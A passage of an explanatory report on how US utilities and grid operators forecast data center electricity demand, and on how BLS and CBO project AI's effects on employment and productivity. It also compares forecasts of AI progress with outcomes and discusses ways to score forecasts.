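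ERCOT turned these results into rules. It moved every new large load back by 180 days, counted data centers at 49.8% of their requests and counted officer-letter loads at 55.4%. A data center with only an officer letter got both discounts:

100 MW requested × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

The two discounts may partly count the same shortfall twice. If many of the officer-letter projects in the back-test were data centers that had not yet filled up, the 55.4% already reflects their low use.

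After these adjustments, ERCOT's 2030 forecast included 37% of the large load that customers had requested, according to RMI. But ERCOT varied the discounts by purpose.

| Purpose | Delay | Data centers | Officer-letter loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on whether supply is adequate | 180 days | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| Planning transmission lines | None | 100% with a contract, 49.8% without | 55.4% |
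| Estimating ERCOT's own fee income | 365 days | 49.8% | 20% |

ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), the source of the transmission figures, put the 2031 peak at 150 to 156 GW, compared with 218 GW before any discount. To forecast its own income, ERCOT wanted a conservative estimate, so it assumed twice the delay and counted little of the load supported by officer letters. A low forecast does more harm when planning lines, while a high one does more harm when setting a budget, but ERCOT did not report its adjustment for caution separately from its best estimate.

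The 49.8% figure is based on a limited record. By spring 2026, ERCOT (2026) had observed only 5.9 GW of large loads in operation, while utilities in 2025 had expected about 78 GW of new data center load by 2030. Most of the tested data centers were also planned before the AI boom. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues for the consulting firm DNV and ERCOT, reports that developers in Texas say planning and permits take four to six years. Data centers built for AI may fill faster or use more of their connection capacity.

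Rosenberg and colleagues also examined meter readings from 54 Texas data centers. Average use was about 20% of the approved connection over the first 1,000 days and rose to 30% by 2,000 days. ERCOT's back-test covered buildings at most about three years old. If their load grew in the same proportion, the back-test's 49.8% would eventually become about 75%. A discount measured soon after data centers open can therefore suit next year's forecast but be much too large for a forecast of 2032.

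For the study's own forecast, the researchers relied less on averages and checked a sample of 81 listings and requests one by one, using permits, satellite images and interviews with developers. They expected data center capacity in Texas, including crypto mines, to grow from 10.2 GW in 2025 to 35.8 GW in 2027. Their low case was 19.4 GW, mainly because it assumed that projects would open a year or two late. Data centers don't always use their full capacity, however, and the researchers expected them to account for 9.2% of ERCOT's peak load in 2035, whereas ERCOT's April 2025 forecast was 27% by 2030. Both estimates drew on ERCOT's data, so the assumptions about how fully data centers use their connections matter at least as much as the count of projects.

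### Making developers pay for what they request

Another approach is to make requests more expensive so that developers file fewer speculative ones. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for data centers served by AEP Ohio. Developers must show that they can pay, cover nonrefundable study costs, and pay a fee if they leave early. For 12 years, they must also pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. A developer that requests 500 MW and uses 300 MW pays for 425 MW.

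This removes most, but not all, of the reward for exaggerating. A developer that needs 425 MW can still ask for 500 MW at no extra cost, so a utility that forecasts the full contracted amount could overestimate load by up to 18%, even if its customers are honest.

Requests to AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, as Bessasparis and colleagues describe. RMI reports that developers signed contracts for 5.6 GW under the tariff, bringing the total under contract to 17.8 GW. That total includes 12.2 GW contracted before the tariff, so comparing it directly with the 30 GW is misleading. If the 30 GW did not include those older contracts, developers signed for less than a fifth of what they had requested.

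The company also cut its 2030 forecast by about a third, to 7.6 GW. Indiana Michigan Power, which adopted similar terms in 2025, cut its forecast by about half, to 3.2 GW. RMI notes that the reduced forecasts still equal 73% and 66% of the companies' respective historic peaks.

Part of the decline might have happened anyway. Georgia Power's expected large loads fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its list, though the list later grew again. Some developers that left Ohio may also have taken real projects to other states. In that case, AEP Ohio's forecast would be more accurate, but the national total would be no smaller.

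Fees also favor developers with more money, whose projects are not necessarily more likely to be built. If the tariff charged $10 a month per kilowatt, a 500 MW request would create a minimum bill of about $610 million over 12 years. A large cloud company could sign for several sites and treat the payments as insurance, while a smaller developer with a real customer might not find a lender. Screening by fees could therefore exclude some projects that would have been built and keep some that a large company holds only as options.

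Utilities are ambivalent about screening out customers. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, found that tariffs meant to screen out speculative data center projects were spreading, but that public opposition, changing state policies and the return utilities earn on new plants complicated them.

### Weighting projects by probability

Instead of counting a project fully or not at all, a forecaster can multiply each one by its chance of going ahead. Suppose a utility has the following requests:

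| Stage | Requested load | Chance of being built | Weighted load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 500 MW | 90% | 450 MW |
| Land, but no contract | 1,000 MW | 40% | 400 MW |
| Inquiry | 1,500 MW | 5% | 75 MW |
| Total | 3,000 MW | | 925 MW |

If finished data centers use only half the power they request, as ERCOT found, the forecast falls to about 460 MW, or 15% of the original requests.

California uses this method for the whole state. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) starts with 23,278 MW of requests, compared with about 1,000 MW of data center load in the state today. The commission multiplies every request by 67%, the highest share of requested load that data centers have reached at Silicon Valley Power, the city of Santa Clara's utility. It then applies a probability of completion based on each project's stage, using two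 sets of probabilities.

| Stage | Requested (MW) | Planning forecast | Load by 2040 (MW) | Local reliability case | Load by 2040 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 | 70% | 2,385 | 100% | 3,408 |
| Active application | 9,587 | 33% | 2,120 | 50% | 3,212 |
| Inquiry | 8,604 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 576 |
| Extra for Silicon Valley Power | | | 350 | | 185 |
| Total | 23,278 | | 4,855 | | 7,381 |

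The extra load arises because the commission counts Silicon Valley Power's requests at 100% in both cases. The utility's queue is so long that when one developer withdraws, another soon takes its place, so the commission forecasts the total load there rather than whether each project will be built.

The commission now assumes that projects without a known schedule take seven years to reach full load, and that those without a signed agreement cannot start for three to five years. In the previous edition, it accepted the start dates in the applications, some of which were unrealistic.

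California uses the lower total to plan supply for the whole state and the higher one to plan local power lines, which a single data center can overload. This keeps the best estimate separate from the safety margin, whereas ERCOT's discounts combine the two. Outsiders can also reproduce both totals from the published figures, which they could not do with the older utility plans that Carvallo and colleagues studied.

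California's forecast is weakest after the mid-2030s, when it levels off because it includes only projects that utilities already know about. The IEA's flat projections for solar power were too low for the years when planners most needed them. The 67% figure is also uncertain because it is based on data centers that mostly predate AI.

### Why projects do not fail independently

A weighted forecast also needs a range, and the usual calculation makes it too narrow because it assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. In the 3,000 MW example, suppose every project is 100 MW. The forecast before the 50% discount is 925 MW. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation is about 190 MW and the chance of getting 400 MW or less is about one in 300.

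But all of these customers depend on spending on AI. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of an AI slowdown, in which signed projects have a 60% chance of going ahead, projects with land a 10% chance and inquiries none. If the overall chances are still 90%, 40% and 5%, the chances without a slowdown must be 100%, 50% and about 7%. The expected load is 1,100 MW without a slowdown and 400 MW with one, which still averages 925 MW. But the standard deviation is now about 350 MW, and the chance of getting 400 MW or less is about one in six.

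Having more projects does not solve the problem. If each project were 10 MW instead of 100 MW, the standard deviation would fall to 60 MW for independent projects, but only to about 310 MW when a slowdown is possible. Failures of individual projects average out across many projects, but a slowdown affects them all at once.

Georgia Power runs thousands of simulations in which each project has its own chances of choosing the site, opening on time and reaching its planned size. The company uses the middle result to adjust its forecast. The range of results is realistic only if the model includes shocks that hit every project together. Bessasparis and colleagues, who describe the model, warn that a correction in AI investment could flatten demand as abruptly as in the 1970s. Forecasters have no data for estimating the odds of this because no such correction has happened during the AI boom. Prediction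 intervals based on past errors lack the same data.

### Better records of what data centers use

All of these methods need measurements, and national data collection is only beginning. In March 2026 EIA (2026) started three voluntary pilot surveys, with online forms in Texas and Washington State and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. The questions covered electricity use, servers, cooling and sources of energy.

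In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA head Tristan Abbey said the agency planned to conduct a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by the end of September, and then develop a mandatory survey (EIA, 2026). This approach was slower than the 2024 emergency survey of crypto miners, which ended with EIA agreeing to destroy the data it had collected.

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers whose computing equipment is designed to use at least 1 MW. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year to collect data for 2026. The proposal leaves open whether companies will have to respond, and Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

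A survey's results can depend heavily on whether companies are required to answer. Fewer than a third of data center companies replied when a Texas agency asked about their water use (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). Companies with half-empty buildings may be the least willing to answer, which would make average use look higher than it is.

EIA may also get data from utilities. On December 1 Congress passed a bill requiring the agency to add computing loads to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Federal energy regulators have approved a requirement that utilities list customers of 50 MW or more in a registry.

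From these measures, forecasters would learn how much electricity data centers used last year, and perhaps what share of their design capacity they reached, but not which planned projects are duplicates. Wilson found that utilities are only beginning to ask customers about their other possible sites. Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act gives the state's utility commission access to contracts between utilities and large customers and encourages it to compare information with PJM and other states. The commission should then be able to identify a project that has signed contracts in two places, but most duplicates are requests that have no contract yet.

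The Energy Department has asked PJM to track continuously whether each project opens or is delayed, reduced or cancelled, according to Howland (2026) in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department mainly wants to charge the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them, but the records would also help with future back-tests by giving forecasters a history of every request, including those that failed.

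### Whether the smaller forecasts are more accurate

Most of the evidence for the new methods is that forecasts fell after utilities adopted them. That would happen even if the methods were wrong, since halving every request without reviewing it would also lower the forecast.

Nobody has yet compared a forecast made under PJM's new rules with the load that followed. The older forecast that PJM did check was 7% too low for July 2025. If customers keep filling buildings faster than expected, a stricter test for near-term projects could make such errors larger. The rules are better suited to later years, when duplicate requests matter more, but PJM applies them less strictly to those years.

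*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on planned shipments of computing equipment instead of requests for power. It estimates that all US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The 90 GW of new data centers in utilities' 2025 filings would use about as much on their own, at the load factor that Dominion measured. This supports cutting the utilities' total, but it doesn't show how much any single utility should cut.

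A fairer test would save each method's current forecasts, along with those from a simple rule such as counting only signed contracts at half their size, and compare them all with the actual load in 2028 and 2030. Wilson and Meyer recommend regular validation and a shared database of large loads. Both would have to include the requests that utilities rejected, since a screen can wrongly exclude projects that are later built.

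### Needing the forecast less

Utilities can also reduce the damage from a wrong forecast. Suppose a utility has 300 MW to spare at the summer peak and 1,500 MW to spare in most other hours. It could connect all 1,100 MW of the data centers in the example without a slowdown, if they agreed to cut their use to 300 MW when power is scarce. If only 400 MW arrived, they would have to cut back less. Either way, the utility would not need to build a plant before it knew how much load would arrive.

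Federal regulators have approved a service of this kind in grid operator SPP's area, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) describes how customers in Texas can register as controllable loads, which ERCOT can turn up or down directly. Data center companies are willing to accept such limits in return for a faster connection, but they and the utilities still lack common operating rules, according to Trabish's *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (2026).

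Flexible connections are harder for data centers than for crypto miners. Meter readings in California show that data centers run at 85% to 90% of their own maximum at nearly all hours, so they have few quiet periods. Unless they have batteries or generators, cutting back means leaving expensive chips idle. Wilson found that no utility's forecast yet included the flexibility of future large loads. Until forecasters include it, a utility might connect a flexible data center and still build a power plant for it.

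Building in stages also limits the loss from a slowdown in demand. Suppose a utility can build a 1,000 MW plant all at once for $2 billion, or build 500 MW for $1.1 billion and decide later whether to build the other half for another $1.1 billion. Staging is cheaper on average unless the chance of needing the second half is above about 82%. If the chance of a slowdown is one in four, staging saves $900 million if the slowdown happens and costs an extra $200 million if it doesn't, for an average saving of $75 million.

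This calculation leaves out the time the second half takes to build. If the utility waits until data centers start filling up, and the plant then takes five years, customers may face several years of shortage. The utility can shorten the wait by preparing the site and permits in advance or by using equipment that comes in small units, such as batteries, though transmission lines are harder to build in small units.

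ERCOT has proposed studying large-load requests and new transmission lines together, in a cycle of about 18 months with a new batch of requests every year. Developers would have less reason to file early just to hold a place, and planners could approve lines for projects that are ready and leave the others for the next batch. ERCOT's board could consider the change in February 2027.

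## Official projections of AI's effects on jobs and output, 2023–2026

Government economists forecast jobs and economic growth by extending past relationships, much as utilities forecast load, and AI could break those relationships too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects US employment ten years ahead, by industry and occupation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, projects economic growth, which largely determines how much tax the government expects to collect. Neither agency profits from a high forecast, so their errors, like EIA's, mostly come from their methods.

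Electricity forecasts already affect job forecasts. In BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, utilities are the fastest-growing major sector, growing 9.8% from 2025 to 2035. Nearly all of that growth comes from rising demand for electricity, some of it from AI. If utilities expect too many data centers, this projection is probably too high as well.

### How BLS projects occupations

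BLS first projects the labor force and the whole economy, then divides employment among about 300 industries, and then estimates how many people each industry will need in each of about 800 occupations. Suppose an industry employs 1 million people, 10% of them clerks. If BLS expects the clerks' share to fall to 8%, it projects 80,000 clerks, a loss of 20,000 jobs. But if it also expects the industry's employment to grow by a quarter, the number of clerks stays at 100,000. AI can change either the clerks' share or the industry's total employment.

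According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau assumes that technology and productivity will advance as they have in the past unless it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. BLS argues that the assumption has generally held because employers take time to work out how to use new technology, but concedes that AI could speed up progress.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also assumes full employment in the final year of the projection. Its projections can therefore show AI moving jobs between occupations but not causing mass unemployment. BLS projects 176.2 million jobs in 2035, 3.5% more than in 2025, but because of this assumption, that total is not evidence that AI will leave overall employment intact.

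*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes how BLS accounted for AI by identifying the occupations that published studies rated as most exposed to it and researching each one. The adjustments were modest. For 2023 to 2033, BLS (2025) projected employment growth of 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals, whose work AI can more easily do.

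BLS now projects that office and administrative jobs will fall 4.0% by 2035, a loss of 752,100, while computer and mathematical jobs will grow 7.3%. The projected fall in office jobs has hardly changed from 3.9% a year earlier, despite rapid progress in AI. BLS now expects sales jobs to fall 1.4%, compared with 2.0% in the earlier projections.

Early data suggest faster losses in some of these jobs. Between May 2024 and May 2025, employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell 0.2%, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, employment in the remaining 17 fell 1.6%. Ten years at that rate would remove 15% of the jobs. But leaving out a fast-growing occupation makes the result look worse, and some of these jobs, such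 as secretarial work, were disappearing long before generative AI.

### How accurate BLS has been

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* and BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* compare the projections for 2014 to 2024 with what happened.

| | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of occupations, 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| Growth in wage and salary jobs outside farming (% a year) | 0.6 | 1.3 |
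| Wage and salary jobs outside farming, 2024 | 149.1 million | 158.6 million |
| Jobs in the information sector, 2024 | 2.71 million | 2.94 million |
| Jobs in utilities, 2024 | 505,000 | 591,000 |

BLS correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink for 19 of 22 groups. To see how much its analysis had added, the bureau compared its projections with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its 2014 share of all jobs. The rule's errors in those shares totaled 11.5 percentage points, which is also how much the mix of jobs changed, since the rule assumes no change. BLS's errors totaled 9.6 points, only about a sixth less than the rule's. For detailed occupations, BLS's errors were about 7% smaller than the rule's.

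BLS did better on office and administrative work, the group it now expects AI to shrink most. That group's share of jobs changed by 2.07 percentage points. BLS projected the right direction but missed by 1.44 points, so it anticipated only about 30% of the change.

An outside review, Heppner's *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2025), also found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. Technology caused the largest errors. BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, but their number grew 553%, to more than five times the projected level.

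BLS blames most of its error in total employment on the strong recoveries after the 2008 recession and the pandemic, which its method does not try to predict. That is a fair defense, since nobody could have foreseen the pandemic in 2014. However, BLS makes its industry figures add up to the total from its model of the whole economy, and its *Projections Evaluations Homepage* notes that it did not evaluate that model or its labor force projections for the decade. The largest error probably began in these unchecked parts of the method.

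Other agencies reuse the BLS estimates. Oregon builds the bureau's AI research into its own projections for 2024 to 2034 (Cunningham, 2026, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*). Like NERC's agreement with PJM, Oregon's agreement with BLS is therefore not independent evidence.

### AI in the federal budget forecast

CBO projects how much the economy can produce when workers and equipment are in normal use. The projection depends on growth in labor, capital, and total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labor and capital cannot account for. A new technology that lets the same people and machines produce more raises TFP.

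CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. In the forecast, AI adds 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 1% larger.

The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, which after ten years would make the economy about 12% larger than CBO forecasts. AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's case, along with tariffs and lower interest rates, and helps it project that the deficit will halve instead of double, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article. An administration that wants to cut taxes or spend more has a reason to forecast fast growth. The reporters Lawder and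 Cowan wrote that officials also predicted growth of 3–4% in 2026, which can be checked in early 2027.

Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS argues that even CBO's small allowance is premature. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his analysis, reports that output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. Luck attributes the increase to companies that kept workers during the pandemic and then needed fewer new ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version of TFP, which adjusts for how hard companies are using their workers and machines, grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. None of six measures of AI use could explain which industries had gained.

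The same analysis estimates that each 0.1 point of productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, and that the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more if the recent gains fade. CBO's allowance for AI is only 0.1 point, or about $300 billion. A $2.2 trillion error would require the productivity growth forecast to be off by about 0.7 points, so most of the risk comes from how CBO interprets the recent trend rather than from what it assumes about AI.

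### Productivity forecasts during the computer boom

American companies bought computers for decades before economists could see much benefit in the productivity figures. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and then almost 3% a year for about the next decade.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), by the Federal Reserve economists Edge, Laubach and Williams, examines how quickly forecasters noticed such shifts. It uses the data forecasters had at the time, because the government later revises its productivity figures. Forecasters took years to recognize both the slowdown of the 1970s and the speedup of the 1990s. A rule that corrects a fixed share of each error, like the one that roughly fits NERC's editions after 1977, described the forecasters' long-run projections very well.

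Some delay was unavoidable because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose yearly growth scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the trend rises by 1 point. The average of n years of data has a standard error of 1.5/√n, so the rise is twice the standard error only after nine years. A rise of 0.1 point, the size of CBO's allowance for AI, would take 900 years to detect. Forecasters therefore cannot use total productivity figures to check CBO's allowance, and need data more directly tied to the technology.

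Forecasters who were late to recognize the fast growth then expected it to last. In January 2001 CBO projected that the government would run surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. It ran deficits instead, mainly because Congress cut taxes and increased spending, but also because the economy grew more slowly than CBO expected. CBO's reviews of its forecasting record list shifts in productivity growth among the main causes of its errors.

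### AI forecasts that can now be scored

Forecasts of AI progress have been tested much sooner than forecasts of its economic effects. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

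| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
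| AI solves a major open math problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster's error was larger than Todd's. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speedup in AI progress would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Utilities made a similar compromise after 1974.

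Todd, who had argued for fast progress, chose which forecasts to compare, so someone else might have chosen a less striking list. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecasts were mostly good. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. The survey's forecasts covered a single year, so an error in the growth rate had less time to compound than in the forecasts for 2026.

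The revenue comparison needs a closer check because OpenAI's reported annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was later revised from $70 billion to $50 billion. News outlets had reported the higher figure in September. Madison Mills of Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that it came from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. The $50 billion figure follows OpenAI's usual accounting.

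The correction does not affect Todd's figure, which dates from July. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026), puts the two companies' total at $105 billion by August, with OpenAI at just over $40 billion on its narrower accounting and Anthropic at $65 billion. Axios (2026) had reported an estimate of about $120 billion in July, so the total is uncertain by at least $15 billion.

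The difference in accounting matters more. OpenAI's $50 billion is 71% of the $70 billion it would have reported using Anthropic's method. If Anthropic sells through partners to the same extent, its $65 billion would be about $46 billion using OpenAI's method. The combined total in the summer would then have been about $86 billion, slightly below the superforecasters' $90 billion. By the end of November OpenAI was at $50 billion, so the total was at least $96 billion unless Anthropic's revenue had fallen. The superforecasters were still too low, but by much less than they were on test scores.

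OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October or November and ended 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. That shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of the industry's growth, but they fit Todd's finding about company leaders.

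### Fast growth in AI, small effects on the economy

Todd acknowledges that most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right that it would not yet have large effects on output or employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, similarly finds that the effects on the labor market so far are small and mixed. Productivity has picked up, but the economists think the cause predates generative AI. Use of AI is growing quickly, although most companies use it lightly or not at all.

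A forecaster can be badly wrong about AI use and still nearly right about the economy, because AI affects only part of the work. Suppose people use AI for 5.7% of their work and it cuts the time those tasks take by a quarter. This saves 5.7% × 25% = 1.4% of all working time. A forecaster who expected people to use AI for 4% of their work would have predicted a saving of 1.0%. That estimate of AI use is 30% too low, but the predicted saving is only 0.4 percentage points too low, an error too small to notice in a single year of national statistics.

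But small shares can quickly become large. You and Bye put the two companies' revenue at about 0.1% of the world economy. If it triples every year, it will be 0.3% of today's world economy after one year, 0.9% after two and 2.7% after three. A forecaster who ignored AI would then make a very small error in the first year and a large one in the third. Similarly, the IEA's forecasts of total energy demand stayed accurate while its solar forecasts failed, because solar was a small share of the total. You and Bye leave open how long such growth can last. They think a slowdown is natural to expect as markets mature, but note that growth sped up in 2026.

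Forecasting jobs also requires estimating how much more customers will buy when something becomes cheaper to produce. If AI lets programmers write 25% more software per hour and customers want 10% more software, employers need 12% fewer programmers (1.10/1.25 = 0.88). If customers want 40% more, employers need 12% more programmers. BLS could perfectly forecast AI's ability to write software and still not know which outcome to expect.

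Comparing forecasts can still expose assumptions that are hard to reconcile. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time of the survey. That is an increase of about 2.7 percentage points a year. If this increase added only the 0.1 point a year to productivity growth that CBO projects, each newly assisted hour would produce only about 4% more than before. Both forecasts could be right if people use AI mostly for minor help or do not use the time they save productively. Otherwise, either the experts overestimate use or CBO underestimates the benefit.

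### What better forecasting would require

Forecasters first need a current measurement of what AI can do and who uses it. BLS took a step toward this in August when it rated 831 occupations by their exposure to AI and put 206 in the top category, TechInformed reported. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how the bureau combined five outside sources. Three rate which tasks AI could help with, but only for AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. BLS warns that a high rating is not a forecast of job losses.

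The Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses provides a baseline for AI use that doesn't depend on AI companies. It asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to within six months. Six months later, the same survey records how many do, so analysts can see whether adoption usually exceeds or falls short of what firms expected. The survey is better at measuring how many firms use AI than how heavily they use it, but most of the economic effect depends on how heavily they use it.

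Agencies also need to keep old forecasts and attach probabilities to new ones. BLS projects an exact number of jobs for each occupation but advises readers to look mainly at the direction and relative size of the change. A student or state planner would learn more from a probability, such as a 20% chance that office jobs will fall by more than a tenth, and reviewers could score it.

The simplest scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open math problem by December 2027, and it did so in September 2026:

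Brier score = (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86

A 7% forecast for an event that happened scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.865. This is very bad, since a perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the event had not happened, the score would have been (0.07 − 0)² = 0.005. Forecasters expect their best score when they publish the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 7% expects to score 0.065 by publishing 7%, 0.070 by publishing 0%, and 0.082 by publishing 20%.

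One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 7% chance should happen about once in 14 times. A forecaster who gave 7% to each of 14 events, one of which happened, would have an average score of 0.066. Scores are also comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy questions.

When forecasts don't include probabilities, reviewers can only count hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review with self-graded predictions, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. This record is more open than most forecasters keep, but readers can't tell whether 48% full hits is excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones.

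Agencies should also decide in advance what evidence would make them revise a forecast. The BLS projection implies that office jobs will fall about 0.4% a year, so the bureau could commit to publishing a new estimate if they fell more than 1% a year for two years in a row. Waiting for a second year would keep the bureau from reacting to one unusual reading, but it would delay the new estimate by a year. Utah's regulators required a similar commitment from the utility PacifiCorp.

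Finally, forecasters should not benefit from a particular result. BLS and CBO meet this condition better than AI companies or the White House, although BLS now relies partly on usage data from two companies that sell AI.

### Existing efforts and the objections to them

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to meeting these requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute published the panel's fifth round in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The panel covers questions that matter to planners, including AI's electricity use. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. Todd scored the participants using the panel's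 archived forecasts.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how people view superforecasters, complained that the institute's blog post about the fifth round left out qualifications that were in the full report. People similarly leave out the conditions attached to official forecasts when they repeat them.

Members of both parties have proposed an AI Data Act to improve the statistics, but statistical agencies may not have the money for better measurement. Luck argues that the cost would be small compared with a budget error of hundreds of billions of dollars. That comparison is persuasive only if better data would have changed the forecast, and CBO could not have learned from a survey of AI use how much extra output to expect from it.

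Small samples are a harder problem. A ten-year projection can be tested only once a decade, and the BLS evaluations for 2012–22 and 2014–24 share eight years. Forecasts on many questions about the next year or two can be scored sooner, as the expert panel's have been. But one event can decide most of a hundred questions about AI, as with planned data centers, so they don't amount to a hundred separate tests.

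Politics may limit government forecasters more than cost or data. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS hours after a weak jobs report, which covered only past employment. If BLS published a 10% chance that AI would cause mass unemployment, opponents of the administration would quote the prediction without the probability. An outside panel can publish such an estimate more safely, but it has less influence than CBO, whose projections Congress normally uses to measure what a bill would cost.
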